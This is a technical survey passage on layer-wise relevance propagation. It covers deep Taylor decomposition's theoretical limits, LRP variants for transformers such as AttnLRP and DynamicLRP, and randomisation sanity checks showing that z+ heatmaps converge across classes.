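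The first restricts where the roots can be. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is reliable only within one linear region. Montavon and colleagues hoped that expanding layer by layer would make good roots easier to find. But the relevances in a lower layer contain the slopes of all the layers above, so they stop being linear when those slopes change. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the roots for a layer must stay within the linear region of the network above it, so the recursion does not widen the choice of roots.

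This holds for the relevances of a layer taken together, but the choice of root for a single neuron can be less restricted. The basic rule's root for $h_1$ is the origin, where $h_2$ is inactive and the network's gradient is no longer $(2, 1)$. The expansion of $h_1$ is still exact, since $3 - 2 = 1$. Sixt and Landgraf accept that, in a network with one hidden layer, a neuron can be expanded at any point on its active side.

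The second proposition concerns roots that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. The relevance of a neuron is then a slope times the difference between its activation and a constant, and the constant disappears on differentiation. For instance, changing the hidden roots in the running example from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 3)$ would halve the relevances of $h_1$ and $h_2$, to 0.5 and 3. But the slopes that pass down to the features would still be 1 and 1, so the features' scores would not change at all. Layer after layer, the slopes multiply into the ordinary gradient by the chain rule. If all neurons in the first layer share the root $\tilde{x}$, the first-order scores are

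$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

which is gradient × input when $\tilde{x} = 0$. The roots in the hidden layers have no effect. This undermines one of the reasons for the method, since Montavon and colleagues wanted to escape the noise in the gradients of deep networks. (Separate roots for $h_1$ and $h_2$ leave more freedom, because each neuron's part of the gradient then multiplies a different distance. That is how the $w^2$ rule reaches $(1.7, 5.3)$.)

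The third proposition covers roots that move with the input, and here the problem is too much freedom. Suppose that the root for $h_2$ is 1 when $h_2 = 6$, and that it moves by $k$ units for each unit that $h_2$ moves:

$$\tilde{h}_2 = 1 + k\,(h_2 - 6).$$

At the input under study, the relevance of $h_2$ is $6 - 1 = 5$ for every value of $k$, but its slope is $1 - k$, which multiplies the messages to the features. These messages have their usual values when $k = 0$, vanish when $k = 1$, and all change sign when $k = 2$. The theory limits where the root can lie but not how fast it can move, so a suitable choice of $k$ for each neuron could justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf call such a theory "clearly insufficient."

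The constant-relevance shortcut never differentiates a moving root, so it avoids this particular freedom. But the choice of direction $v$ still allows many different scores, even in a single layer. In the running example, moving only $x_1$ puts the roots at $(2, 2)$ and $(-3, 2)$ and gives scores of $(7, 0)$. Moving only $x_2$ puts them at $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -1)$ and gives $(0, 7)$. Both pairs of scores are conserved and non-negative. Requiring non-negative roots excludes both choices. If the messages must also be non-negative, the scores can still be anything from $(2, 5)$ to $(4, 3)$, so even these restrictions don't determine which feature matters more.

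Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that four axioms determine uniquely. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms, and the requirements that Montavon and colleagues set out narrow the choice without determining a unique method.

Smooth activation functions, such as Softplus (a rounded version of ReLU), have no linear regions to confine the roots, but the fourth proposition shows that they introduce higher-order derivatives. Each layer of the recursion differentiates the result of the layer above, so a network with $n$ layers involves derivatives up to order $n$. It is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

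### Testing where the roots lie

Nothing in the constant-relevance shortcut forces the roots to stay in the right linear region, so Sixt and Landgraf computed them explicitly. Their network had three ReLU layers of ten neurons and ten inputs, with random weights and biases of zero or less. They did not train it, since they wanted a counterexample and one network is enough for that. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1 and carried out two checks:

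- The gradient at the root should equal the gradient at the input. This is necessary for the two points to share a linear region but not sufficient, because a region with a different gradient could lie between them.
- The root should change the network's output, since a point with the same output can't explain why the output is large.

For the γ rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.70% of the roots passed the first check, and 13.85% of them left the output unchanged. The test also included the basic, $w^2$ and z⁺ rules, and none of the rules reached 100% on the first check. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks, which can have far more linear regions, to do worse.

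The result refutes the idea that the standard rules automatically choose valid roots, but it is less informative about how much the heatmaps are degraded. The first check compares gradients of the whole network, and the example of $h_1$ and the origin shows that a neuron's expansion can be exact even when that check fails. Some of the unchanged outputs may also be harmless, since an inactive neuron's root is the input itself. The paper's pseudocode also differs from the derivation, moving each point in proportion to the neuron's relevance instead of its activation. The two agree only where $c_j = 1$. The percentages for a random network therefore shouldn't be read as error rates for trained ones.

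### The case for the rules without the theorem

The rules may be sound even if their derivation is flawed. Bach and colleagues proposed the basic rule and the αβ rule, which includes the z⁺ rule as a special case, before the derivation existed. The general formula also conserves relevance for every direction that reaches a root, whether or not Taylor's theorem applies to the network as a whole. One can therefore use the Taylor view as a guide to designing rules and judge the results by other means. The short workshop paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* takes roughly this approach. It starts from a decomposition regarded as correct for a single neuron, then adds complications one at a time, changing the original decomposition as little as possible.

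The derivation is a useful guide to choosing a rule. It shows which root each rule compares the input with, as listed in the table above, so a user can reject a rule whose root is an impossible input. The $w^2$ rule suits features that can take any value, the $z^+$ rule suits ReLU activations, and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule suits pixels.

The rules with non-negative messages are also more stable. In the running example, when an input crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, $h_1$ switches off and gradient × input jumps from $(4, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$. The $w^2$ scores stay at $(1, 4)$ and the z⁺ scores at $(1.67, 3.33)$. A neuron that is about to switch off has almost no relevance, and if none of its messages can be negative, none can be larger than that relevance. Under the basic rule, $h_1$ still sends messages of about 2 and −2 just before it switches off.

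Experiments can also guide the choice of rule. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* varied the parameters β and γ for three image classifiers and tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 ImageNet images first. Setting β too high or γ too low made the scores less faithful to the network. This kind of test does not require root points, but it has the weaknesses of feature flipping.

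Sixt and Landgraf object that the type of input doesn't determine a unique root, as the range from $(2, 5)$ to $(4, 3)$ illustrates. They also quote a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and colleagues, which advises inspecting the layers of the network and asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. This is reasonable for designing a display, but it leaves the choice of rule, and therefore the ranking of the features, to the user's taste.

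Sixt and Landgraf's objection is strongest against claims that the theory makes the heatmaps trustworthy. They cite a 2022 overview in which Holzinger and colleagues say that LRP's theoretical underpinning makes it trustworthy and robust. The propositions leave little support for that claim, so any particular rule has to be justified by tests, and passing one test may not be enough. When Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, the z⁺ heatmaps marked the right object but looked the same for a wrong answer.

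## Relevance propagation in transformers

The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. It processes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), each represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. The LRP rules of 2015 assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple activation function. Three parts of a transformer work differently:

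- Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend on the input, so attention multiplies two computed quantities.
- Softmax turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
- Layer normalisation shifts and rescales activations so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1.

Softmax and layer normalisation are curved functions, so they have no linear regions where a first-order expansion is exact. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation of LRP to transformers, measured the relevance of attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. It did not propagate relevance back to the input tokens.

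### Why products count twice

Gradient × input counts a product of two signals twice (see the section on Taylor decomposition). For $y = a \cdot b$, the slopes are $b$ and $a$, so each factor gets a score of $a \cdot b = y$ and the scores add up to $2y$. The basic LRP rule has the same problem if it treats each factor in turn as the input and the other as a fixed weight. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that this doubles the total relevance at every matrix product in attention.

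They correct this by halving the scores, as Hesse and colleagues do, so that $R_a = R_b = y/2$ and the sum is $y$ again. In a Taylor expansion at the input, the slope terms add up to $2y$ and the constant term is $-y$. Dividing the constant term equally between the factors, as they do, leads to this split. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same answer, because the product is zero if either factor is zero.

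The two factors get equal shares even when their values are very different. For example, factors of 1 and 6 each get 3. As the first section showed for $x_1 x_2$, a reference other than zero can give a different split.

### Treating weights and normalisation factors as constants

Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. Normalising the running example's hidden activations, 1 and 6, gives −1 and 1. Doubling them to 2 and 12 gives −1 and 1 again. Since rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, gradient × input scores must add up to zero. Real networks add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive how much relevance then gets through:

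$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance survives.

Ali and colleagues treat the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. This makes the normalisation and attention layers linear, so the basic LRP rule applies. In practice, this means blocking gradients through these terms and running ordinary gradient × input. This removes the double counting in the attention average, because only one factor of each product can receive relevance. The drawback is that the explanation shows which tokens supplied information but not why they received attention.

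They tested this on transformers for film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. The baselines were plain gradient × input and four methods based on attention weights. In one test, they started with an empty input, added the highest-scoring tokens first and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. For SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the results were:

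| Terms treated as constant | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None (gradient × input) | 0.847 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 |
| Normalisation factors | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.908 |

Almost all of the improvement came from normalisation. On IMDB, a set of longer reviews, holding only the attention weights constant lowered the result from 0.920 to 0.911. Combining the two did best on all nine datasets. It also came much closer to conservation than gradient × input, whose totals on the digits were almost anticorrelated with the network's output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that this early implementation applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and omitted the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks between them.

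### AttnLRP step by step

AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights, so it can score the computations that determine where a token attends. It uses the ε rule for linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions with one input and one output. The other rules are easiest to follow on a small example.

Suppose a token attends to two others, whose values (the information they supply) are 8 and 4. The raw attention scores are $u = (1.10, 0)$, which softmax converts to the weights $s = (0.75, 0.25)$. The output is $0.75 \cdot 8 + 0.25 \cdot 4 = 7$, and we set its relevance to 7 too.

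**The matrix product.** The output is a sum of two products, 6 and 1. The ε rule first divides the relevance among these products, and each product then gives half to its weight and half to its value. The weights get $(3, 0.5)$ and the values get $(3, 0.5)$. For a full matrix product $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, the two steps combine into

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp}).$$

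The same rule applies where the network computes the raw scores, which are products of two vectors called queries and keys.

**Softmax.** Achtibat and colleagues expand softmax around the actual input instead of a root. The slope of weight $s_j$ with respect to score $u_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise. Multiplying each slope by $u_i$ and by $R(s_j)/s_j$, then summing over $j$, gives

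$$R(u_i) = u_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big).$$

In the example, the first score gets $1.10 \cdot (3 - 0.75 \cdot 3.5) \approx 0.41$ and the second gets 0. The weights had a relevance of 3.5, so about 3.09 goes to the expansion's constant term. The method of Ali and colleagues would instead assign 6 and 1 to the values, which conserves the full 7 but gives the scores no relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant term by noting that softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a bias. They also tried forcing conservation, either by dividing the constant equally among the inputs or by passing relevance straight through. In the language model LLaMA 2-7B, forcing conservation produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The scores grow this large because a raw score of zero can receive relevance,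 which the next rule divides by that zero.

The softmax rule applies gradient × input to one layer, so its relevances also depend on where the zero point of the raw scores is set. Adding 1 to both raw scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances from $(0.41, 0)$ to $(0.79, -0.38)$.

In normalisation layers, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division by the standard deviation, which is equivalent to treating the standard deviation as constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion at zero. This justification is weak because the slope at zero is 1,000 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, whereas the division actually scales the activations 1 and 6 by 0.4. The stronger, practical argument is that an expansion at the actual input loses almost all the relevance.

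The procedure takes one backward pass with modified gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models and uses the average absolute score in place of the average squared gradient. The two can differ considerably, since a feature with a large gradient still scores near zero if its value is usually near zero.

### How AttnLRP performed

Achtibat and colleagues tested four main models: the image classifier ViT-B-16 and the language models LLaMA 2-7B, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL. Mixtral routes each token to a few of its "expert" blocks. For ViT-B-16 and LLaMA 2-7B, they removed pixels or tokens, once starting with the highest-scoring and once with the lowest-scoring, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL, they counted how often the highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher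 values are better in every column.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
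| Constant attention weights, ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Constant attention weights, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers. The other baselines were SmoothGrad, GradCAM, unweighted rollout, AtMan (which suppresses attention to one token at a time) and, for images only, KernelSHAP (which approximates Shapley values). None beat AttnLRP on these measures.

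For images, most of the gain came from the γ rule in the linear layers, which raised the result from 2.53 to 6.06 when attention weights were treated as constant. Propagating relevance through the attention weights added only 0.13. Two larger image models, ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, showed the same pattern. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping softmax in image models when speed matters.

The attention rules matter more in language models, but they account for only part of the improvement. On Wikipedia text, they raised the result from 7.85 to 9.49. The feed-forward blocks in LLaMA 2 also multiply two signals, and splitting relevance equally between them raised the result to 10.93. For Mixtral, the attention rules raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, adding the feed-forward rules raised it to 0.78, and adding the rules for routing between experts raised it to 0.96. Ali and colleagues had not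 covered these feed-forward and routing layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the earlier method to make this comparison.

The largest model tested in the AttnLRP paper was Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters. Applying AttnLRP to a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with a full-length input required more memory than four 40-gigabyte graphics processors have.

### Relevance for positions

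Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so transformers need a positional encoding. Some add a position vector to each token's embedding. Others, including the LLaMA models, use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that positions must receive relevance too. When a position vector is added to the token embedding, they apply the ε rule to the sum. If one component of the embedding is 3 and the position adds 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 for the embedding and 1 for the position. For rotary encoding, they treat each layer's rotation as an extra input and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its content relevance and of its position relevance in every layer.

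Bakish and colleagues argue that ignoring added position vectors violates conservation. This is true only if one treats the embedding and its position as separate inputs and discards the position's share of the relevance. Ali and colleagues treated the two as a single input, so no relevance was missing. Bakish and colleagues' own final scores aren't conserved, because they leave out all negative relevance.

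The only baseline was AttnLRP. The table shows the error from adding tokens back to an empty input in order of relevance. This error is the area under the curve of the squared difference from the original output, so lower is better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Content and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
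| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The combined method beat AttnLRP in every row, but position scores alone did slightly better than the combined method on two of the tasks. Under rotary encoding, the position scores come from the relevance of queries and keys, which also carry information about the words, so this result doesn't show that word order matters more than content.

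How the scores were added up also contributed. When Bakish and colleagues repeated the LLaMA 2-7B test without summing positive contributions separately across layers, the area under the activation curve (higher is better) fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. On three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, the full method was better than AttnLRP by about 4 percentage points on average for the predicted class when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it was worse in half the comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

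### Rules for operations instead of layers

AttnLRP's software needs a custom version of each supported model. In December 2025, *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias) introduced DynamicLRP, which instead assigns rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. A new architecture needs no new rules if all its operations already have them.

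The graph doesn't always hold the numbers that LRP needs. For $c = a + b$, both slopes are 1, so the software doesn't need to store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance and applies the postponed steps.

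DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. The models included language, image and speech models, as well as Mamba, which doesn't use attention. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, even if the rule gives a poor explanation. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. Bach and colleagues had used this method as an example of a rule that conserves relevance but explains little.

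The direct comparisons used two image classifiers and scored each method by the area between removal curves. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library, and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. Lee and Millan Arias had tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP in that test and skipped the softmax, so the tie mainly confirms that the software works. DynamicLRP ran about 60% faster than AttnLRP but used about 70% more memory.

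They also tested question answering with RoBERTa-large (335 million parameters) and Flan-T5-large (780 million). The highest-scoring token was in the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large.

### Using relevance to change a model's behaviour

AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the network, and researchers can test these scores by switching neurons off, just as they test the input scores by removing tokens. Le and Li (2026) used the neuron scores in *CRANE* to look for language-specific neurons in LLaMA 2-7B. Switching off the neurons selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%. However, accuracy on an English test also fell, from 45.8% to 35.2%. The scores identified neurons that matter for accuracy, but many of these neurons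 serve more than one language.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions about images or sound. Its method, LIME, computes the share of relevance that the image or sound tokens receive as the model generates each word. It then adjusts the keys and values to increase that share, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original predictions. LIME doesn't change the model's weights, and it discards the adjustments after each word.

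LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The best of five competing methods reached 87.0%. When the same model wrote captions, the share of sentences mentioning an object that wasn't there fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (72%, down from 75.2%).

The image's share of the relevance rose from 10% to 17%, which is unsurprising because LIME directly optimises that share. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the scores capture something about how the model uses the image, though scores can be useful for steering a model even if they don't divide its output correctly among the inputs.

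## Heatmaps that stay the same when the model changes

A relevance score describes a particular trained network, so replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of this, which some popular methods failed. Later work found that the z⁺ rule also fails, which can be explained with a little matrix algebra.

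### The randomisation test

The main version of the test is called cascading randomisation:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Give the layer nearest the output random weights, and recompute the heatmap for the same image and class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

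A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained.

Adebayo and colleagues applied both versions to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between heatmaps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The others were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of matching patches, and a comparison of the heatmaps' edges.

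The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their heatmaps changed as the weights did. GradCAM scales the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps did not change at any stage. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass.

Setting values to zero can hide a change in the weights. In the running example, suppose new output weights turn $f = h_1 + h_2$ into $h_2 - 5h_1$. The gradient at $(3, 2)$ changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(-4, 7)$. Guided backpropagation replaces the $-5$ with zero and gives $(1, 2)$, as it would for any other negative weight on $h_1$.

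Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps identical even when early layers were random. In their own tests, randomising the last layer of VGG-16 still left the heatmaps unchanged. The method therefore fails, but less completely than it appears to in the original figures.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, how much the heatmaps appear to change depends on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input. Pixels coded as zero always score zero, so random gradients still leave a recognisable digit on an empty background.

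Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient heatmaps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. Many gradient × input scores changed sign, but the heatmap kept the shape of the digit, and guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A viewer could mistake either of these two heatmaps for a sensible explanation, although the networks had learned no real connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, which uses no network but produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

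### How the z⁺ rule loses the class

The 2018 experiments did not include the z⁺ rule. Sixt and colleagues explained its behaviour by writing each layer's rule as a matrix $Z$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to input $i$. In a network with $n$ layers, the scores are

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R_{\text{output}}.$$

Under the z⁺ rule no entry is negative, and without biases each column adds up to 1. The product of three such matrices might be

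$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.604 & 0.580 \\ 0.396 & 0.420 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose all the relevance for "cat" starts at the first neuron of the top layer and all the relevance for "dog" at the second. The two heatmaps are then the columns of the product. With only the first matrix, the heatmaps are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, which rank the two pixels in opposite orders. With two matrices they are $(0.64, 0.36)$ and $(0.52, 0.48)$, and with all three they are almost the same.

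At the first pixel, the gap between the two heatmaps shrinks from 0.4 to 0.12 to 0.024. Each new matrix multiplies the gap by the difference between the two entries in its top row, which is 0.3 for the second matrix and 0.2 for the third. This difference is always smaller than 1 when all entries are positive and each column adds up to 1. A fourth layer with a difference of 0.3 would reduce the gap to about 0.007.

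In larger layers, each new column is a weighted average of the old columns, so the columns keep moving closer together. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of a single column $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^{T}$, and multiplying it by any starting relevance $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^{T} v = (\gamma^{T} v)\, c.$$

The class and the later layers affect only the number $\gamma^{T} v$. Software normally rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes that number's magnitude and leaves at most its sign. The column $c$ still depends on the image and the early layers, so the heatmap can look sensible even though it contains no information about the class.

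Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a single direction if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, products of random non-negative matrices converged, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

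Convolutional layers can converge more slowly because each neuron covers only a small patch. The columns for different positions never mix if each patch is a single position, but they do if patches overlap. In the last layers of ResNet-50, mixing across the whole image is considerable because the grid is only 7 by 7.

### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. One was cascading randomisation, and another left the network unchanged and compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. The SSIM of these two heatmaps was very close to 1 (identical) for rules that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for other methods. In one example, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were visually indistinguishable.

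The third test replaced the relevance of a late layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means the two results point in the same direction. Under the z⁺ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

The same algebra applies to any rule with non-negative messages, including the $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule as filters that remove negative terms during the backward pass, and argues that this filtering makes the heatmap look more like the input.

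### Which rules escape

Negative messages can prevent the convergence, and the running example's hidden layer shows why. The table gives the fraction of each hidden neuron's relevance that goes to $x_1$, leaving the bias out of the denominator. The gap, which is the difference between the two fractions, is the factor by which one such layer would multiply the difference between two heatmaps.

| Rule | From $h_1$ to $x_1$ | From $h_2$ to $x_1$ | Gap |
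|---|---|---|---|
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, limits 0 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| $w^2$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| z⁺ | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| γ, with $\gamma = 1$ | 1.50 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Basic | 3.00 | 0.43 | 2.57 |

The non-negative rules all have a gap below 1, so stacking similar layers would make the heatmaps for different classes converge. The basic rule has a gap of 2.57 because $h_1$ sends 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, which pushes the heatmaps apart. The γ rule has a gap close to 1 in this example.

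But negative messages don't always prevent convergence in real networks. Sixt and colleagues found that the α2β1 rule converged despite having them. With the more extreme α5β4 rule, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisy.

Of the methods Sixt and colleagues tested that change the backward pass, only two avoided convergence. One was the basic rule, which equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. The other was DeepLIFT, which passes back differences between the network's activations for the input and for a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad avoid the problem because they average ordinary gradients.

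Composite strategies only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, the composite that uses the basic rule in the dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers did respond to randomisation. But the dense layers could only make whole areas of the heatmap stronger or weaker, without changing which details stood out within an area. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting the brightness of an 8 by 8 grid, for a last convolutional layer of that size. On ResNet-50, which averages over all positions before its single dense layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

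Another remedy is to subtract the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the class under study. The result is more specific to that class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the two heatmaps have already converged, so the subtraction leaves only the small difference between them.

### The dispute over CLEVR

z⁺ heatmaps may barely depend on the later layers, but they did well in a test where the correct explanation was known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background is uniform and each simple question concerns one object, so the relevance should fall on that object.

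Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For the correct answers, they measured how much of the relevance fell on the right object. For an object covering N pixels, they also counted how many of the N highest-scoring pixels lay on it.

| Method | Share of relevance on the object | Share of top pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z⁺, with $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ at the input) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
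| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test but did better than the gradient and GradCAM, which had passed it. Arras and colleagues concluded that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to rank methods. They suggested that the convergence might matter mainly in extremely deep networks, since theirs had 12 layers. The near-perfect convergence in the six-layer network counts against this.

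The scores in the table also depend on the settings. Arras and colleagues tuned each method's settings, including how to combine the colour channels, on these same questions. Integrated gradients, for example, would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 if its reference had been a black image. The ε rule also did very poorly when used in every layer, so a rule that keeps information about the class can still be bad at locating objects.

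Their benchmark explains only the answer that the network gives. It therefore cannot detect whether the heatmap would be the same for a different answer. Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy on the full set of questions, close to the 93.3% of the original. They then compared 1,000 z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answer with two alternatives:

- When they explained a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", the heatmap did not visibly change.
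- When they asked a different question about the same picture, the heatmap highlighted other regions. About ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale.

The difference comes from the architecture. The model is a relation network, which compares parts of a picture in pairs. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 by 8 grid of features, and the network attaches an encoding of the question to each of the $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ pairs of grid positions before passing them to the dense layers. The question encoder and the convolutional layers are trained together, so the encoding for "tiny cyan sphere" matches the features at the sphere's position better than those elsewhere. This match changes the activations, which the z⁺ rule uses to divide relevance. But the network chooses between "cube" and "sphere" in the final layers, which have little influence left on the relevance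 by the time it reaches the pixels.

Both findings can be true because the heatmaps locate the object in question but do not show why the network chose one answer over another. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the final layers so that the network answered "sphere" for cubes, the heatmap would not reveal the change.

Some similarity between the heatmaps for different answers is reasonable, because the network needs information from the same object whether the answer is "cube" or "sphere". Arras and colleagues make a related argument about image classifiers, which detect the same features for every class and combine them differently only at the end. But the same edge could count for "cube" and against "sphere", and a non-negative score cannot show that difference.

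### Objections to the randomisation test

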